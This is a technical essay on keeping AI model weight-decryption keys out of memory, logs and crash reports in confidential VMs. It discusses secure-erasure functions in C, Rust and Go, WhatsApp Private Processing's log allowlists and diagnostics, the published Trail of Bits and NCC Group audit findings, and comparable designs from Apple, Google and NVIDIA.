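The 2023 edition of the C standard, C23, adds `memset_explicit`, a version of `memset` for erasing secrets. According to the standard, the function is intended to always perform the write, whatever optimizations the compiler applies. Gustedt (2023), in *Re*, a message to the musl mailing list, mentions long discussions in the standards committee about how much the function could guarantee. In *Implement memset_explicit*, a discussion among compiler developers, one participant says the function should be secure rather than fast.

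C libraries have been slow to add it. fuz (2024), in *lib/libc/string*, proposed adding it to FreeBSD in October 2024. Huettel (2026), in *The GNU C Library version 2.43 is now available*, announced the January 2026 release that added the function to the GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use. Musl, common in small container images, did not have it in June 2025, when its maintainer Felker (2025), in *Re*, wrote that he had not started merging the C23 additions. Developers on older systems can often use `explicit_bzero`, which gives the same protection against the compiler. Neither function clears copies in registers or temporary stack space.

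Rust programs commonly use the zeroize library, which overwrites a value with volatile writes and adds a barrier that stops the compiler from reordering them. A programmer can also wrap a key so that the library erases it automatically when the variable goes out of scope, which prevents the forgotten erasure calls that Yang and colleagues found in C projects. The library is relevant to the first copy in the table because Confidential Containers' guest components, including the Data Hub, are Rust programs.

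The wrapper can also leave keys in memory. Rust may copy a value's bytes when a program moves it from one variable to another, and the library erases only the final location. When a list outgrows its memory, Rust moves it to a larger block and leaves the old contents behind. Automatic erasure does not run if the program aborts, which is when a core dump is most likely.

Go's `runtime/secret` package goes further by having the language's own runtime do the erasing. The developer zx2c4 proposed it in *runtime/secret* (2017), and it first appeared in Go 1.26 in February 2026. A program passes a function to `secret.Do`, which runs the function and then clears the registers and stack it used, even if the function fails with an error. According to Go's *New secret package* (2025), if the runtime has to move the stack while the function runs, it also clears the old stack.

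Go's `secret` package is still an experiment in Go 1.27, released in August 2026, and developers have to turn it on when building a program. Go (2026) lists one change to the package in that release, which extends protection to tasks that a function run through `secret.Do` starts in parallel. According to the documentation, Go's *secret* (2026), the package supports only Linux on the two main 64-bit processor types. On other systems, `secret.Do` runs the function without protection and gives no error.

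Heap memory is the main weakness. The runtime erases it only after the program has dropped every reference to it and the garbage collector has detected this, which may take a while. The package does not protect global variables. It also suits keys better than weights, because if a loader allocated space for 140 GB of decrypted weights inside `secret.Do`, the runtime would have to track and later erase all of it. For results that should survive, the documentation advises copying them into memory the caller has provided. *Go feature*, an introduction to the package, recommends it mainly to developers of cryptographic libraries.

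### Whether erasing a key is worth the effort

Some developers doubt that erasure achieves much. Responding to Percival's article, *zero-ing is not enough* (Kagamin, 2014) argued that an attacker would find it easier to steal the whole key from the heap than to collect traces from registers. Its example was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read up to 64 KB of a server's memory per request. A web server uses its private key for new connections all day, so it can't permanently erase the key while it is running.

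Erasing a key helps against an attacker who reads memory after the program has finished with it. Yang and colleagues cite an OpenSSH flaw, fixed in January 2016, that let a malicious server read a user's private keys, partly because attempts to erase them from memory had failed. Forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if someone later breaks into a computer, also works only if the computer has actually destroyed the old keys.

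A weight key that the server needs only while loading is a good candidate for erasure. If loading takes one minute and the server then runs for 30 days, it needs the key for one minute in 43,200. If the server opens its network port only after loading, outsiders cannot send requests during that minute. If erasure reaches every copy of the key, a later core dump, heap dump or swapped page would not contain it. Locking the key's pages against swap and excluding them from dumps protect it during loading, when the server still needs it and cannot erase it.

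Erasing the key doesn't stop an attacker who can run programs on the server from copying the weights, but it can help against the many flaws that only leak memory in pieces. With a flaw like Heartbleed, which leaks up to 64 KB per request, a single request could reveal the key, but an attacker would need more than two million to read 140 GB of weights, even if no two returned the same data and the weights were in main memory.

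An attacker who can run programs in the guest may not need the old copy of the key, because the Data Hub may fetch the key again on request. To prevent this, the owner could have the key broker release the key only once for each start of the VM. The server would then need a new VM after every crash, which is slower but also removes whatever the crashed program left in memory.

Kagamin's argument is much stronger for the weights. The GPU needs them for every request, so the server can't erase the copy in GPU memory while it is in service. It can still erase the copies in main memory after loading. Chow and colleagues' desktop computer cleared memory at about 2 GB per second, so clearing 140 GB would take 70 seconds, and current servers are much faster.

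But their modified kernel would not have cleared those copies. It left file contents in memory on the assumption that they were harmless because they were already on disk, and for simplicity it made no exception for file systems held in memory. That assumption is wrong for decrypted weights in a tmpfs, since the disk has only the encrypted version. With `init_on_free`, Linux also clears these pages when it frees them. The copy on the GPU remains until the driver or a reset clears it.

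## WhatsApp Private Processing: running a service without shells or open logs

A server that has erased its weight key still holds the plaintext weights, and its operators still have to find out why it slows down or crashes. Meta has a similar problem with WhatsApp messages. Its Private Processing service runs AI models in confidential VMs to summarise unread messages and suggest wording, and the company promises that its own engineers can't read what users send. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper last revised on October 20, 2026, explains how the company runs the service without most of the usual tools for inspecting a machine.

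The service uses AMD SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The orchestrator, a program in one confidential VM, receives each request and passes it to models in other VMs. Before sending anything, the WhatsApp app checks the orchestrator's attestation evidence and a signed proof that Cloudflare has recorded the VM image's hash. The VMs have no ordinary network interface, so all traffic passes through a few controlled channels to the host.

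### What may leave the VM

Meta has disabled remote login and console access on production VMs. Information about how the service is running leaves in four ways:

| Channel | Content | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Text logs | Lines that programs print or write to a log | Only lines that match an approved pattern leave |
| Structured logs | Fixed fields, such as a request ID, an error class and a stack trace | The program redacts fields before sending them |
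| Counters | Numbers, such as error counts and memory use | Meta reviews the list of counters in advance |
| Remote diagnostics | Answers to a small set of commands, and crash reports | Restricted commands and rate limits |

Text logs are the hardest to control because a program can print anything. Meta handles them in four steps:

1. A program's output goes to rsyslog, a standard Linux logging tool, with a label that identifies the service.
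2. Rsyslog writes the full text to a file that stays inside the VM.
3. It also passes each line to an exporter, which discards lines that match no pattern on the allowlist.
4. The exporter sends the remaining lines through the host to Meta's logging system.

The allowlist is part of the measured image, so an engineer can't loosen it without changing the hash. The allowlist is also more flexible than an agent policy, which has to permit or refuse a container's whole output. But a pattern can be too broad. For example, one that allows any text after "could not load" also allows a key there. Each service's team writes its own patterns and has to review them regularly.

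Meta exports service counters without filtering them inside the VM, because they contain only numbers. Four 64-bit counters could hold a 256-bit weight key, but this is very unlikely to happen by accident. An insider who did it deliberately would have to put the code into an image that outside researchers may later inspect.

Operators run diagnostics remotely instead of through a shell, using a small program in the VM called TEE Secure Analysis. It accepts only a restricted set of queries and limits how often an operator can make some of them. These limits are dependable because they are built into the program, but the list of people allowed to use it is outside the VM, so someone who controlled the host could probably ignore that list.

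Crash reports contain a stack trace, which a reporting tool produces by matching addresses on the stack to function names. If the program has overwritten part of its stack, some of those "addresses" may be pieces of a message or a key, so Meta leaves out any entry, or frame, that the tool can't match to a function.

### The unfiltered start-up phase

The allowlist does not apply when a VM first starts, so logs can leave without restriction. This "setup phase", as Meta calls it, lasts until the VM has generated a key pair for TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, and linked it to the attestation report. The VM can't return to the setup phase afterward.

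This exception is reasonable for messages. No phone can open an encrypted connection before the key pair exists, so the VM has no messages to leak. Engineers also need detailed logs to fix the driver failures and wrong settings that appear during start-up.

A weight key, however, could easily arrive during this phase. A server has to fetch the key and load the model before it can answer requests, so a developer might well leave the TLS key pair until last. Any log line containing the weight key would then go straight to the operator's logging system. Contrast's initializer printed its secret before the application started, and an allowlist that was not yet active would not have stopped it.

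The white paper also leaves some doubt about when the phase ends. According to its section on attestation, the VM generates a new key pair for each client that connects. Taken literally, this and the definition of the phase would leave logs unfiltered until the first client connected, which on a spare server could be hours after the model had loaded. The definition may come from an earlier design. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security company NCC Group, described a VM that generated one key pair each time it started.

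A system that receives a weight key should end the unfiltered phase earlier:

1. The guest boots, starts its drivers and checks the GPU with unrestricted logs, while it holds no secrets.
2. It turns on the filters, with no way to turn them off before the next boot.
3. It attests to the key broker and receives the weight key.
4. It decrypts and loads the model, and only approved log lines leave.

The code that enforces this order has to be in the measured image, or the broker can't rely on it. Loading faults, such as a damaged file or too little GPU memory, occur after the filters are on, so the developer has to provide an approved error code for each likely fault in advance.

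### Which controls would protect weights

Meta designed the service mainly to protect messages. Some of its controls work equally well for weights, and others don't help at all.

| Control | Value for a model owner |
|---|---|
| No login or console | High, because a shell would expose both the key and the weights |
| Log allowlist | High, if it is active before the key arrives |
| Rate limits on diagnostics | High for 140 GB of weights, low for a 32-byte key |
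| Stack frames left out of crash reports | Useful, because a stray frame could contain part of a key |
| No storage of requests | None, because the weights stay in memory while the server runs |
| Anonymous routing, which hides who sent a request | None |
| Published hash of each model | Shows which model the VM loaded but does not keep it secret |

Meta owns both the models and the machines, so it has less need to hide the weights from the operator. The host passes the model files to the VM, which checks their hashes before loading them. The white paper doesn't describe encrypting these files or using a weight key. A company using this design in someone else's data centre would have to add both.

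It would also have to consider web search, an optional feature that sends text out of the VM by design. A model can write up to five search queries per prompt, of up to 100 characters each, and the VM sends them in plaintext to Meta's other systems. An attacker who had taken over the program could fit a 64-character weight key into a single query. The limits protect the weights much better, because sending 140 GB at one byte per character would take 280 million prompts.

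### What Trail of Bits found

Meta hired Trail of Bits to audit the service before launch. Six consultants examined the source code and tested VMs on Meta's machines in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. By August, Meta had resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved.

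One high-severity finding concerned environment variables. At start-up, the host gave the VM a small virtual disk of certificates and settings, including a file that set the environment variables for a monitoring service. One Linux environment variable makes a program load an additional library, and a Meta engineer with access to the host could have used it to run code with full privileges inside the VM. Attestation would still have succeeded because the measurement did not cover the disk. In the auditors' example, the malicious code sends users' data out through the logs. If a server received a weight key later in its start-up, the code would already be running when the key arrived.

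Meta's VMs now accept only a fixed set of environment variables. Each value can be at most 50 characters long and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. A path to a file in another directory needs a slash, so it fails the check. A fixed set like this would also stop the host from turning on GPU core dumps through CUDA's environment variables.

A less serious flaw was that the script that copied files from the same disk followed symbolic links. The host could have used this to make the script copy the VM's private TLS keys to a place where they might end up in logs. The same flaw would have exposed a weight key stored in a file. Meta changed the script to reject unsafe links.

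The guest also left unnecessary input/output ports open to the host. One belonged to the serial console, a text connection on which Linux can print start-up messages. Text sent there would bypass the log filter, although the production image already had console login and early boot messages turned off. The host could use another port to supply data that might end up in the wrong part of the guest's memory. Meta's kernel now accepts only listed ports and allows the serial port only in debug mode.

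In a related high-severity finding, the host could give the guest false descriptions of its hardware. The guest processed these at boot, and they could contain instructions to read or change the guest's memory. Meta's new start-up code compares the descriptions with a hash included in the measurement.

Another high-severity finding would matter even more to a model owner, since all the weights go to the GPU. The VMs turned on NVIDIA's confidential mode but did not verify the GPU's attestation evidence, so a malicious device could have posed as the GPU, recorded everything it received and passed the work to a real GPU without protection. Meta's VMs now check the evidence before the main program starts.

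The app checked that AMD's guest policy had debug mode off, but it ignored several other protections in the policy. One hides even the encrypted contents of memory from the host, and another excludes a type of add-on memory that could make physical attacks easier. Hess and colleagues rated this as informational, their lowest level. Meta partly resolved it by turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, and the app now checks that it is off. Meta's kernel did not support the remaining settings, and the company said it was working with vendors to add them.

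Logging on the phone remained unresolved. When the server returned certain errors, the app could write the whole response to its own log, which Meta engineers with the right permissions could read. Meta planned to keep some of these records for 30 days and others for 90. It replied that it relied on code review and on collecting as little data as possible. The auditors rated the risk as low, but no filter in the VM can stop this kind of leak, because the response leaves the VM over the user's encrypted connection. If a server put a weight decryption key in an error message, the app could decrypt the message and send the key to Meta's logs.

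Two high-severity findings were only partly resolved. Meta could not yet prove cryptographically that every processor in the system was one of its own, and outsiders could not rebuild the VM images from source. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model as all patched, but the audit's own list of fixes is more reliable.

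Hess and colleagues considered the threat of a Meta engineer or an outside reviewer stealing model weights, but none of their findings describes a way to do it. They did not review the log filter, which they listed as a proposed extension to the system. Commenting on Meta's plan to run programs in containers inside the VM, they warned that a shared log folder without redaction or access controls would give an intruder more data to steal. The unfiltered log files in the current design carry a similar risk.

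### What NCC Group found

NCC Group's review included logging and counters. Bakos Lang and colleagues spent 115 person-days on the service in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings. One of the most serious was that the hypervisor could assign extra network interfaces to the VM. Until Meta corrected this, private data could have left through those interfaces without passing through the log filter.

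Two other findings concerned non-ASCII text in exported logs and a TLS private key stored unencrypted inside the VM. The host can't read the key, but an intruder inside the VM could.

By the end of the review, Meta had fixed 16 of the 21 findings. It had accepted the risk of four and left one open because of planned development. NCC Group rated none of these five higher than low.

### How Apple, Google and NVIDIA handle the same problem

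Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device. Apple said when it announced the service in June 2024 that the servers had no remote shell and no general-purpose logging. Only structured records that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave the servers. Meta lets programs print free text and then filters it, so a badly written filter pattern can cause a leak. Apple's design avoids that mistake, but a programmer can still put the wrong value in an approved field.

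Google's Encrypted Zone, still a preview, is less complete. According to its documentation, the system does not yet control standard output, where programs normally print. Until it does, an owner should assume that a weight key printed there can leak, however strict the other rules are.

In NVIDIA's reference architecture, the model provider filters what a program reports, and the operator collects it. This is better suited to protecting weights than Meta's arrangement, in which one company both writes the filters and receives the logs.

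NVIDIA also has a rule for break-glass access, which is emergency access that the system normally blocks. The safest way to provide it is to use a separate diagnostic image that can't get the weight key from the key broker, as with a debug image in Confidential Space.

NVIDIA's acceptance tests include attempts to log in, attach a debugger and dump memory, all of which should fail before the owner trusts the system with a real model. Trail of Bits also recommends testing that forbidden actions fail, and one of its findings shows why. Meta's VMs were supposed to check private files, such as models, against the public record before starting. When the auditors altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main program started anyway. Meta has since fixed this. Approved log lines still need to be tested with dummy secrets, which would probably have caught the Contrast leaks.

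### What outsiders can verify

| System | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private Processing | Image hashes, and the programs and log filters in released images | Private models and prompts, and Cloudflare's record |
| Private Cloud Compute | Published images of the production software, and the source code of some components | Apple's hardware and manufacturing |
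| Encrypted Zone | Whether text printed to standard output leaves the system | That programs print no secrets there |
| NVIDIA's architecture | Nothing about a particular deployment, unless its owner publishes the results | The model provider's and operator's own tests |

Meta promises to give eligible researchers its released images, and they can check the allowlist for patterns that are too broad. If an image contains a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep confidential, the release can typically take up to 90 days. Researchers have to work mainly from compiled programs, because neither 2025 audit found the images fully reproducible from public source code.

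The phone's check also depends on Cloudflare. At the time of the audit, the app did not check which of Meta's records at Cloudflare listed an image. An engineer could have registered an image with extra logging in an unmonitored test record, and the app would have accepted it. Meta fixed this but has not resolved Hess and colleagues' more basic concern that Cloudflare and Meta could together rewrite old entries without leaving a cryptographic trace.

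A model provider that follows NVIDIA's architecture can check its own deployment more closely than outside researchers can check Meta's or Apple's, because it builds the image, sets the broker's rules and can run the acceptance tests itself. The public can't see any of this, but the weights at risk are the provider's own.

### The cost of repairs

sysdesign-wiki's *Meta — Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) quotes Meta as saying that observability and debuggability "can be at odds with the goal of confidential computing".

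Suppose a model server starts crashing twice a day with an unexpected error. The allowlist has no pattern for the new message, so engineers can see the crashes but not the message. To see it, they have to add a pattern, get the change reviewed, build a new image, publish its hash and replace the running VMs. Meta normally updates its base image once a week, so without an emergency release they could wait days to read the message. Replacing a VM also destroys the full log inside it, which may have been the best evidence.

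Crash reports may be least useful for some of the most serious faults. Attackers exploit memory errors that overwrite a program's stack, and these errors are likely to produce the frames that Meta leaves out of the reports. Engineers may have to reproduce such a crash on a test machine to learn more.

Meta can handle these difficulties better than most companies. It has many similar servers, so its engineers can use counters to check whether a fault is linked to a particular software version or type of GPU, and they can test with invented messages. A model owner with one server in a customer's data centre has much less to compare. Before installation, that owner should prepare error codes for the likely faults and agree with the customer how long an outage may last, because each new log line will need a new image and a new approved hash at the key broker.
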